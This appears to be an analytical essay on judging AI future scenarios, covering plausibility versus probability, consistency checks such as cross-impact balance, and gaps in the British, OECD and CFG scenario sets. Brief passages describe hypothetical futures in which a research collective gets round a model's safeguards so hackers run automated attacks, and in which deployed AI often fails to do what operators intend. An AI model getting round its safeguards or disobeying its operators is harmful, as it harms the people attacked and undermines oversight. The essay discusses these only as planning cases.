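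Adding uncertain steps to a scenario makes it less probable but, on at least one theory, not necessarily less plausible. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* draws on the English economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed measuring uncertainty by how surprised a person would be if something happened. Unlike probabilities, these measures don't have to add up to a fixed total, so someone might be unsurprised if house prices rose and equally unsurprised if they fell. In Shackle's system a chain of events is exactly as surprising as its most surprising link, so ten unsurprising steps make an unsurprising story. That story can also be improbable, so a reader who isn't surprised by it shouldn't conclude that it is likely.

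The 11% figure is easy to misuse as well. It holds only if the steps are independent, and in a good scenario they are not, because each step helps to cause the next. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 50% chance. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, and calculated that a 50% chance of clearing each would give Trump about a 2% chance of winning it. Trump cleared all six, and a candidate who had survived the first three was stronger than Silver had assumed, so 50% was too low for the rest. Multiplying is right if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but the product is the chance of the whole story, and the ending could also come about in another way.

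### How detail persuades

Professional forecasters break the conjunction rule even though they know it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment on 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year.

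Every case covered by the second question is also covered by the first, so the second answer should have been lower. The geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension, more than three times as high. Poland was then under martial law, and an invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension that they had not thought of. Forecasts of a 30% fall in American oil consumption showed the same pattern, averaging 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall plus a dramatic rise in oil prices.

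No analyst contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman had also tested students who saw both. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. Critics, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, replied that in ordinary speech "probable" need not mean what it means in mathematics. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's results partly supports the critics. When a question about men's ages and heart attacks asked for percentages, 65% of respondents broke the rule, but only 25% did when it asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description.

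Readers of an AI scenario, like the Istanbul analysts, see a detailed story and are not asked about the event alone. A simple check is to write down only the ending, such as "unemployment in the United States will exceed 10% in June 2028", and give it a probability before reading the story. If the full story then seems likelier than that, its detail has swayed the reader. A reader may reasonably raise the probability of the ending too, as investors may have done after the Citrini memo, but the full story must still be less likely than the ending.

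Kahneman and Tversky also described the simulation heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily one can imagine it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to win.

In a footnote to its essay, the AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario in great detail may lead the writer to overestimate its likelihood, because unwritten scenarios are harder to picture. The group adds that being concrete can make a writer more confident while they are still confused about whatever the story glossed over, and it thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring on one scenario. It also notes that a story doesn't show which parts the writer is sure of, and that a line like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States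 nationalizes AGI" is awkward in fiction. Its remedies are outside reviewers, policies that would work in many different worlds, and more scenarios with different starting points.

Considering more scenarios can create a new error. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' predictions, tested scenario exercises and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists and well-read outsiders about the future of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of the Japanese economy. They gave probabilities for a set of outcomes that covered every case, so the probabilities should have added up to one. He compared their answers with and without working through stories of how the outcomes could come about.

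After considering the stories, people gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one. Each outcome had come to seem more likely, but people did not lower the probabilities of the others to compensate. The effect was strongest in the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually his better forecasters. It was weaker in the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea and could more easily dismiss a story that didn't fit it. The exercise did not improve the forecasts. It led people to give higher probabilities to dramatic changes such as the break-up of Canada, which did not happen.

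Tversky and Derek Koehler had measured the same tendency in a simpler setting in 1994. One group of students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%. Naming specific causes brought them to mind. A set of AI scenarios has the same effect on its readers, and if it gives no probabilities, nothing prompts them to check that their own estimates add up.

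### Loosening expectations

Scenario planners can reasonably reply that they were not trying to estimate odds. Most managers and officials are too sure that the future will resemble the recent past. A vivid story about a different future may weaken that expectation, and if it does so by making the unfamiliar seem a little too likely, the two errors may cancel out. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, made roughly this argument in 1993.

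Disaster planning gives some support for using scenarios that are plausible but improbable. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran workshops in which officials and businesses worked through such disasters. Wiek and colleagues credit these workshops for the agency's fast response to Superstorm Sandy in 2012, but they do not show how it would have responded without the workshops. They also note that in the last few days before landfall, officials used probabilistic weather forecasts to decide where to send people and money, and that a range of plausible paths for the storm would have made those decisions harder.

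The reply assumes that asking for plausible futures loosens people's thinking. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* with 264 graduates recruited online. The participants studied diagrams of the forces that affect British house prices, saw the current median price of £264,244, and gave a high and a low value for the median a year later. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" ones.

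| Wording | Average gap between high and low, simple diagram | Average gap, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

The word "plausible" produced a slightly wider range than "probable", and "surprising" roughly doubled it. In a second task, on deaths from Covid-19, the plausible and probable ranges did not differ significantly. "Surprising" again produced wider ranges overall, but the effect appeared only among people who saw the simple diagram, where a few enormous guesses raised the average. A questionnaire confirmed that people understood "plausible" and "probable" similarly. The participants were not experts in either subject, and real workshops last much longer than the study's twenty minutes. Even so, a planner who wants people to think beyond the familiar would do better to ask what would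 surprise them.

Schoemaker measured the effect of scenarios by asking people, before and after the exercise, for a best guess and a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. A wider range shows that people feel less certain, which improves their judgment only if they were too certain to begin with. This is why Tetlock's experts could do the exercise and end up with worse judgment. Many people underestimated AI in the early 2020s, and a scenario with a faster timetable was probably a useful shock to them. For someone who has read a dozen such scenarios, another one is more likely to reinforce a fixed expectation.

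The method also depends on readers not betting on an outcome, which governments can seldom avoid. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* criticises policymakers for using fictional scenarios to predict how AI and other new technologies will affect security. It says a common tactic is to switch from probabilities to possibilities and focus on how bad each outcome would be. Brookings grants that this avoids some mistakes of probabilistic thinking, but says it is still prone to many biases.

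Schneider's objection to climate scenarios without probabilities also applies to AI scenarios when a government has to divide a budget. Suppose two threats would each cost a country £10 billion, and preventing either would cost £500 million. If the first has a 20% chance of happening, preventing it is worth up to £2 billion. If the second has a 1% chance, preventing it is worth at most £100 million. Both threats may be plausible, and the second may well make the better story, but the government should pay to prevent only the first.

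## Internal consistency

A scenario is internally consistent if no part of it makes another part impossible or leaves it unexplained. A scenario can fail this test even if each part is plausible on its own. Suppose a story has AI doing most of the work of junior lawyers by 2028 and law firms hiring a record number of graduates in 2029. Either could happen, but a story that includes both needs a reason why firms would pay people to do what a machine does more cheaply.

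Writers who refuse to give probabilities have a particular reason to care about internal consistency, since anyone can check a scenario for contradictions as soon as it is published. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats consistency as a substitute for testing a scenario against the facts, which nobody can do until the period it covers arrives.

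### Consistent with what?

Kosow points out that consistency is always relative to something else and depends on the rule used to judge it. Some methods test whether two developments could coexist. Others test whether one would tend to cause or prevent the other, which is harder to satisfy. For example, wide use of AI and full employment could coexist, but if using AI tends to reduce employment, a scenario with both must include something that limits the job losses.

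A scenario's narrative can contradict itself or the scores published with it. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science gives each future a narrative and a row of scores. The narrative of Slow Burn gives access to models a score of 3 out of 5, while an annex on changes since the earlier edition gives it a 2. The slip is harmless in itself, but an official who copies the annex's score into a spreadsheet will test policy against a different future from a colleague who read the narrative.

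A scenario's story and its simulation can agree on figures but differ on causes. Kosow studied a project that combined stories about water management in Lima up to 2040 with a computer simulation. The figures broadly agreed with the stories, but the team had compared the causes in the two only in places, and Kosow rated the agreement between those causes at 2 out of 6.

Scenarios in a set should also agree about how the world works. If the same cause has opposite effects in two of them, the writers should explain why. In the British set's Transformation Economy, many office workers lose their jobs to AI, they spend less, and growth suffers. In Take-Off, even more people lose their jobs, but the economy booms. The Government Office for Science explains that in Take-Off the rich spend heavily on luxuries and investors put large sums into British AI infrastructure. But in Transformation Economy,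 high energy prices and planning rules stop Britain from building enough computing capacity, and neither scenario includes a new UK policy that would change them. The narratives do not explain why these obstacles matter so much less in Take-Off.

Consistency can also conflict with what the users of a set of scenarios want. At the end of the Lima project, the team knowingly broke the consistent structure of one of its four scenarios to keep the support of the group working on them.

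### From 32 combinations to five

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, is a systematic way to look for contradictions before writing a scenario. Analysts list the factors that matter and the possible outcomes for each, then compare the outcomes two at a time and strike out the pairs that cannot occur together. They then discard every combination of outcomes that contains one of those pairs.

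*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used the method to build its first set of AI futures in 2023. Desk research and expert workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each of the five, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The two for capability were gradual improvement in tools that respond when asked, and an early form of artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

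The team then tested each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so this took 40 judgments. That is more than the 32 full combinations, but two outcomes are much easier to think about together than five. If each uncertainty had five outcomes, there would be only 250 pairs to judge, compared with 3,125 full combinations.

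Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. Ruling out two pairs removes at most 16. The team got down to 13 combinations, so if it ruled out only pairs, it must have ruled out at least three. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and interesting. The writers replaced the crude extremes with scores from 1 to 5 and worked out the narratives.

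Judging outcomes in pairs can produce conflicting judgments when a third factor is added. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because big technology firms would probably have driven the progress. They thought controlled access fitted best with close cooperation between countries, because cooperation is difficult if nobody controls who has the technology. But they also thought high capability fitted best with poor cooperation, because it could set off an arms race. No scenario can satisfy all three judgments. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which combines high capability with controlled access, GO-Science scored cooperation at 2 out of 5. That is a reasonable choice, but the screening has no rule for weighing one factor's influence against another's.

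The screening tests pairs of factors, so it also misses contradictions within a single factor. In 2023, the effect of AI on jobs was part of "use", so the screening could not compare job losses with the level of use. In one of the five scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, automation upset the labour market even though the scenario scored a middling 3 for use. When the Office revised the scenarios in 2026, it made job losses a separate uncertainty and raised the score for use to 5, because job losses on that scale would require far more firms to adopt AI.

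### Adding up the influences

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart devised in 2001, does weigh the influences between factors against one another. Unlike the older, probabilistic cross-impact analysis, it needs no probabilities. Experts first list the factors and the possible states of each (Weimer-Jehle 2009, *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*). They then score how strongly each state directly promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3, with 0 for no influence. Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores a state gives to the different states of one factor add up to zero, since promoting one outcome hinders the others.

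A scenario is one state for each factor. To check it, the analyst takes each factor in turn and adds up the scores that the other states in the scenario give to each of its possible states. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total. Ties are allowed. In symbols,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)  for every factor j and every state l

where zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score that this state gives to state l of factor j.

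To show the arithmetic, this table uses invented scores for three factors from AI scenarios: the pace of capability, adoption and labour displacement (jobs lost to AI).

| Influence of ... | on narrow adoption | on wide adoption | on low displacement | on high displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Fast capability | −3 | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| Narrow adoption | | | +3 | −3 |
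| Wide adoption | | | −1 | +1 |
| Low displacement | 0 | 0 | | |
| High displacement | +2 | −2 | | |

Fast progress strongly promotes wide adoption. Narrow adoption almost rules out high displacement, since firms cannot replace people with tools they do not use. High displacement causes a backlash that holds adoption back. Nothing influences capability, which keeps the example small.

The scenario with fast progress, narrow adoption and low displacement fails. Fast progress gives wide adoption +3 and low displacement gives it 0, for a total of +3. Narrow adoption totals −3, so adoption should be wide. Because each factor here has two states whose scores sum to zero, one total per factor is enough. A positive total favours wide adoption or high displacement, and a negative total favours narrow adoption or low displacement.

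| Capability, adoption, displacement | Total for wide adoption | Total for high displacement | Does it hold together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, wide, high | +3 − 2 = +1 | +2 + 1 = +3 | Yes |
| Fast, wide, low | +3 + 0 = +3 | +2 + 1 = +3 | No, displacement should be high |
| Fast, narrow, high | +3 − 2 = +1 | +2 − 3 = −1 | No, both should change |
| Fast, narrow, low | +3 + 0 = +3 | +2 − 3 = −1 | No, adoption should be wide |
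| Slow, wide, high | −1 − 2 = −3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | No, both should change |
| Slow, wide, low | −1 + 0 = −1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | No, adoption should be narrow |
| Slow, narrow, high | −1 − 2 = −3 | −2 − 3 = −5 | No, displacement should be low |
| Slow, narrow, low | −1 + 0 = −1 | −2 − 3 = −5 | Yes |

Two of the eight combinations pass, and they resemble Take-Off and Slow Burn in the British set. But that set also contains Augmented Growth, in which AI improves quickly, most of the economy adopts it and unemployment stays stable, much like the failed combination in the second row. According to the Office, law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. The table includes none of these factors. A failed combination may therefore still be possible, since failure only means that the listed factors do not account for it. It then makes sense to ask what would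 have to be added.

With more factors, the results are harder to guess. Weimer-Jehle gives an example of five acquaintances who each agree, disagree or have no opinion on some question, and who influence one another. Of the 243 possible combinations, two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same view, although neither influences the other directly.

The scoring soon becomes laborious, however. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used 15 factors with three states each for Germany's energy transition, which required 1,890 scores and gave more than 14 million possible combinations. They had a single language model play a panel of five experts who argued over the scores. They warn that passing the test does not guarantee a coherent narrative. The sums cover only the listed influences, while a story also has dates,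 characters and an order of events.

### The climate panel's storylines

In 2012 Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied the method to the emissions scenarios that the United Nations climate panel had published in 2000. The panel's writers had built their storylines by discussion and judgment. Schweizer and Kriegler inferred from the storylines how the writers had assumed the factors influenced one another, then calculated how consistent each storyline was. According to Kosow, they found that the storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set left out several fully consistent scenarios.

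Kosow notes that a computer simulation can only check the parts of a storyline that it represents, and usually leaves out much of the politics. Modellers had often assumed that turning a storyline into a simulation would expose its contradictions.

A poor result in this exercise doesn't prove a storyline wrong, because someone who read the panel's text differently would have entered different scores. Schweizer and Kriegler also knew more than the panel did in 2000, and hindsight can affect judgments about which factors promote others. In *Reflections on cross-impact balances*, Schweizer describes also using the method on scenarios in advance, which avoids the hindsight problem. The missing scenarios seem the more serious finding. Critics can find a contradiction in a published storyline, but nobody can criticise or prepare for a scenario that the panel never wrote. Missing scenarios are a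 problem with a set's range as much as with its consistency.

### "Is the world in equilibrium?"

Scoring how factors influence one another is a clumsy way to check a story about governments and companies, because they make choices and react to each other. For such stories, the AI Futures Project suggests asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" At each point in the story, the writer checks whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. This is similar to a Nash equilibrium in game theory. If an actor has not made an obvious move, the writer has to add the move or explain why the actor didn't make it. For example, if rival countries sign an AI treaty, the writer should expect each of them to look for ways to break it.

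The AI Futures Project ran into this kind of problem in one of its own stories. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had built an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. But a robust agreement would be much harder to reach if neither side could verify the other's compliance, and much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The writers therefore added a crash programme to develop it to an earlier part of the story, and named the programme after Operation Warp Speed, the American drive to produce Covid-19 vaccines. The change also altered their view of what governments should do now.

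The same question is useful for judging the British scenarios. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet most firms use it to produce more and keep their staff. A firm that cut its staff could undercut the rest, so the scenario needs a reason why this doesn't happen. The legal barriers the Office mentions are not very convincing, because in Transformation Economy, where AI is equally capable, competition leads firms to accept the legal risks. The shortage of computing power is a better explanation, and the scenario depends on it more than a casual reader would notice.

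A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that leaders do not always follow incentives, citing President Trump's tariffs and incoherent export policy. The reader argued that if the Chinese president insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy would shift enormously even though the country's interests had not changed. A footnote in the essay already partly addresses this objection. It allows for actors who are ignorant, fail to coordinate or overlook an option, as long as the writer makes the reason explicit.

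That reply is fair, but it makes the test easier to pass, because a writer could use an explicit reason such as "the president was angry" to justify almost anything. It would be better to ask whether the leader or government has acted that way before. A story in which Trump imposes a sudden tariff passes easily, but one in which he quietly accepts foreign inspectors in American data centres needs more support, even if a strategist could show that it was in the country's interest.

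### Futures that would have failed

Experts who score influences can only draw on what they know about how the world works now. In 2005 the management scholars Theo Postma and Franz Liebl argued that requiring consistency therefore excludes surprises, including trends that run in opposite directions at once. Kosow mentions a related criticism from people who study large social and technical transitions, that inconsistencies are often signs of change under way. In 1988 almost any expert would have given a strongly negative score to the combination of a Soviet Union with hundreds of thousands of soldiers in East Germany and a united Germany inside NATO, but Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it two years later.

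The Government Office for Science built the British set on the assumption that higher capability generally brings higher adoption, so the set is a good test of the objection. The invented table represents this assumption with the +3 that fast capability gives to wide adoption. If owners and governments instead restrict AI more tightly as it becomes more capable, the score could be −1. Changing that one score changes which of two very different futures counts as consistent. Fast progress with narrow adoption and low displacement becomes consistent, with totals of −1 and −1. The scenario of mass displacement becomes inconsistent, because its total for wide adoption falls to −3.

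If the score is +1, so that capability promotes adoption only weakly, none of the four combinations with fast progress is consistent. If the analyst keeps moving each factor to the state with the higher total, the scenario cycles. Firms adopt AI, people lose their jobs, the backlash forces firms to use less AI, jobs recover, and firms start adopting again. This is a believable account of the 2030s, even though every stage of it fails the consistency test. Weimer-Jehle's procedure does detect such cycles, but teams that keep only the consistent combinations wrongly discard them.

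Ross and Ross have a partial remedy. Their panel attached a confidence level to each score, and they reran the analysis many times with random changes to the scores, making larger changes where confidence was low. They could then report how often each combination stayed consistent. This shows when a conclusion depends on one doubtful score. It helps much less with the Gorbachev problem, and they acknowledge that their method does not model a break in the system itself.

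On the evidence so far, an expert could defend scoring the influence of AI capability on adoption as weak (+1) as easily as strong (+3). The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task that AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Business adoption in Britain more than doubled from late 2023, but only about one firm in four was using AI by 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. The two measures are not comparable, and firms may need time to catch up.

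The assumption has shaped the set. In the 2026 edition, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The 2023 edition included a scenario with very capable AI and little use of it, Unpredictable Advanced AI, but the revision merged it into Take-Off. The Department of Health and Social Care has since adapted the new set to plan how the health and care system would deploy advanced AI. Because the department took advanced AI for granted, it chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI, and in all three the wider economy has already adopted it.

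## The range of a scenario set

A health department that tests its plans against only those three futures won't learn how the plans would work if AI became very capable but the rest of the economy adopted it slowly. That missing future is a gap in the set's range. Range is the share of the futures that matter to users that a scenario set represents, and a future matters to users if it would change what they should do. The same scenarios can therefore have a good range for an employment ministry and a poor one for an army.

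Adding scenarios does not necessarily widen the range. A seaside council could commission ten scenarios that differ only in how far the sea rises and still have nothing on whether young people will move away. Extreme scenarios don't guarantee a good range either. A scenario in which AI cures every disease is very different from one in which AI kills everyone, but neither is much use to an official worried about accountants losing their jobs.

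### What a set can miss

Writers may set the end points of a factor too close together. In the British set, the highest score for global cooperation describes a world in which countries still compete over AI but agree on shared standards for governing it. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes far more cooperation, with the American and Chinese governments holding back superintelligence. The Government Office for Science therefore treats such a slowdown as implausible for 2030. The office may be right, but its set will give little help to a British official who wants to plan for a deal between the two governments.

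A set can also lack an important combination even if its extremes are far apart. Six uncertainties with five scores each allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the Government Office for Science wrote scenarios for five. Most of the others differ too little to matter, but some are important. In both British scenarios with a capability score of 3, where AI can do most of a remote worker's job, AI systems generally do what their operators intend. Security is weak only in Open Frontier, where AI is least capable, and in Take-Off, where it is most capable. The set therefore has no future in which AI can do most office work but often misbehaves. That seems a serious omission, because firms under pressure to cut costs might well use such systems.

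Missing factors are the hardest gaps to notice in a scenario set. Suppose a planner in 1990 had written scenarios for British high streets that varied incomes, rents and car ownership. The set would have missed online shopping however widely it varied those factors, and checking every combination of them would not have revealed the omission.

### Surprises in past sets

Reviews of old scenario studies have found few surprises in them. The European Environment Agency summarises two. The first, from 1999, was by a commission on American national security led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. It examined 20 scenario studies of the country's security and found that they all tended to extend the worries of the day and rarely considered developments that could lead to something startling. Eleven of them had this problem even though they used Shell's method or a variant of it,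 which is meant to make people question their expectations. The commission's own main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In 2005 Philip van Notten and colleagues compared how 22 scenario studies handled discontinuities, or sudden breaks with the past. Half included none. Of the 11 that included any, ten were developed through group discussion and judgment rather than a formal method. None of the model-based studies included one. A simulation calculates change from equations the modeller has written, often to match past data, so a sharp break will seldom appear unless someone puts it there.

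Twenty-two studies is a small sample, and a scenario set can include a surprise without including the right one. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that adding numbers makes a set more complete.

Postma and Liebl, who argued that requiring consistency excludes surprises, also suggested remedies. Planners can build scenarios from many observed trends instead of two driving forces, which rules out fewer combinations at the start. They can pick an unlikely event and ask what would have to happen for it to occur, or combine trends that seem to contradict each other and discuss whether they really do. Open Frontier, in the British set, resembles the result of combining such trends. In that scenario, AI spreads through the economy, but the leading AI companies lose market value because businesses find cheaper, freely available models good enough.

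### Finding the futures where a plan fails

In scenario discovery, planners start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they usually write the scenarios first and then test a policy against them. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the method in *Thinking inside the box* (2010), using a proposed American requirement for renewable energy as their example.

The analyst needs a computer model and a clear definition of failure, such as a scheme running out of money. She lists the uncertain inputs, chooses a range of values for each, and runs the model thousands of times with different combinations. She marks every run as a success or a failure. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a set of limits on a few of the inputs, that contains many failures and few successes. One common algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly shaves a thin slice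 off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining runs. The analyst describes the final box in words, and that description is the scenario.

Two measures show how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

In an invented example, a government plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the plan fails if it exceeds its budget. An analyst varies the share of office work that AI automates by 2030 (0 to 40%), the share of displaced workers who find a new job within a year (20 to 70%), and how late the plan starts. She spreads 10,000 runs evenly over these ranges, and the plan exceeds its budget in 1,200 of them.

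| Limits of the box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates over 20% of office work; under 50% of displaced workers find a job | 3,000 | 1,140 | 95% | 38% |
| Over 30%; under 40% | 1,000 | 900 | 75% | 90% |
| Over 35%; under 30% | 250 | 250 | 21% | 100% |

The widest box contains nearly all the failures, but it describes them poorly because the scheme succeeds in most of the futures inside it. The scheme always fails in the narrowest box, but four-fifths of the failures lie outside it. The middle box is the most useful, but it leaves out 300 failures, so the analyst removes the runs inside it and searches again. If the scheme starts more than two years late in 200 of the remaining failures, she has found a second scenario, and the two together cover 1,100 of the 1,200 failures, or 92%.

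This gives the range of a scenario set a numerical measure, which sets written in a workshop don't have. It also justifies the number of scenarios, because the analyst adds another only if it captures failures that the others miss.

A density of 90% depends on how the analyst spread the runs, so it does not mean that the scheme has a 90% chance of failing in such a future. Even an equal spread is a choice, as it was when Wigley and Raper gave the climate panel's scenarios equal weight. Scenario discovery is good at finding combinations that people would overlook, but it cannot find anything outside the model. If the true re-employment rate turned out to be 10%, no run would have included it. Van Notten's result is therefore a warning about scenario discovery too.

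RAND researchers tested scenario discovery with managers, technical staff and elected officials at a Southern California water agency, comparing it with ordinary scenarios and probabilistic forecasts. According to the European Environment Agency, participants rated scenario discovery the most valuable for planning and for choosing between plans, but the hardest to understand and explain. They rated ordinary scenarios the easiest and most objective, and scenario discovery the least objective. The last rating is odd, since an algorithm had set the scenarios' boundaries. Perhaps participants saw a scenario defined by the failure of a plan as an argument against that plan.

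AI scenarios seldom come from a model that can be run thousands of times, but one recent set does. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, uses an economic model to compute three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

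Across the three scenarios, growth and job losses rise roughly together. A finance minister might worry more about a future in which many people lose their jobs and the economy hardly grows, since there would be little extra tax revenue to help them. Running the model thousands of times, varying the pace of AI and the disruption it causes independently, would show whether its equations allow that future and which policies fail in it.

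### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, published a set of scenarios in February 2026 that differ mainly in the pace of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) extends the trend in the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, to mid-2030 under four assumptions.

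| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks | Tasks on websites | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours | 4 minutes | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doublings keep their current pace | 24 days | 14 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
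| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The lowest scenario was already out of date on software when it appeared. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and by February 2026 AI had reached 12-hour software tasks, according to the Government Office for Science. The set also has a large gap in the middle, where the length of software tasks jumps from 2 days to 24 days. The experts the team consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to perform at about the level of Progress Slows or Progress Continues, so the gap falls in the range they thought most likely.

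In the four main scenarios, AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly the same rates relative to one another as they do now. The team relaxed this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. In Forgetful AI, for example, systems become good at planning and creative work but can't reliably learn anything new after their training. In Digital-Only AI, they do professional work on a computer but remain clumsy in the physical world. The variants widen the set considerably, but each assumes only one pace of progress.

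Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the set is not exhaustive and give the example of a missing scenario in which AI advances quickly until 2027 and then plateaus. A more important omission for policy is that the scenarios describe almost nothing except capability. None of the four specifies who owns the best systems, whether those systems obey their operators, or what happens to employment. They also leave open why progress might slow. It might stall because the methods stop working, investors leave or governments intervene, and a minister would need a different response in each case.

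### Speed and concentration

*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, addresses ownership directly. Its five scenarios vary by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. They are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. CFG admits that the two dimensions are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

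Giving a scenario two endings widens the range without requiring a second full story. The two versions of Plateau share a story until 2027, when the leading AI company gambles on a huge training run. In A Bright Winter, the run brings only modest gains, investment dries up, and people spend the next two years finding good uses for the AI they already have. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a research collective finds a way round its safeguards. Hackers then use the uncensored versions for automated attacks that cripple shops and local governments. A reader can see which event separates the two futures. But the label is misleading, because a scenario called Plateau now includes a breakthrough.

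CFG introduced the two variables late, as a simplification. It began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. CFG describes four rules for discarding combinations, and applying them leaves 210. The team then used its judgment to sort these into ten storylines, which it revised after consulting experts.

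CFG also dropped some combinations that were possible. One rule excludes futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. That is a poor reason to exclude a future from a set meant for testing policy, because an official deciding whether to ban such models would see the futures that favour a ban and not the ones that count against it.

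Another rule excludes scenarios in which the American and Chinese governments enter an all-out race before AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically, on the grounds that neither government would make AI that high a priority until then. But governments can race towards a technology before anyone has it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

A third rule discards scenarios in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, America's lead over China is under a year, and there is no international agreement. CFG considered these conditions contradictory, and they are if the leading developer is American. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead, America's lead would be negative, and all three conditions could hold. So the rule excludes scenarios in which China is clearly ahead and there is no international agreement, which many American and European officials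 would consider among the most important to plan for.

The choice of factors also limits the set. CFG left job loss out of its nine factors because it saw unemployment as mostly a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The Government Office for Science included job loss, and its scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but job losses that score 2 in one and 4 in the other. An employment ministry would find this pair more useful than anything in the other two sets, because it can ask what causes the difference in job losses.

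| Future in 2030 | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | CFG | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardly better than in 2025 | Yes | Close, in A Bright Winter | No, even slow progress leaves AI well ahead of 2026 |
| Equally capable AI, very different job losses | No | Not a separate factor | Yes |
| A major incident sharply slows AI development | No | Yes, in Diplomacy | No |
| China far ahead, with no treaty | No | Removed by a screening rule | No, though it might overtake America later |

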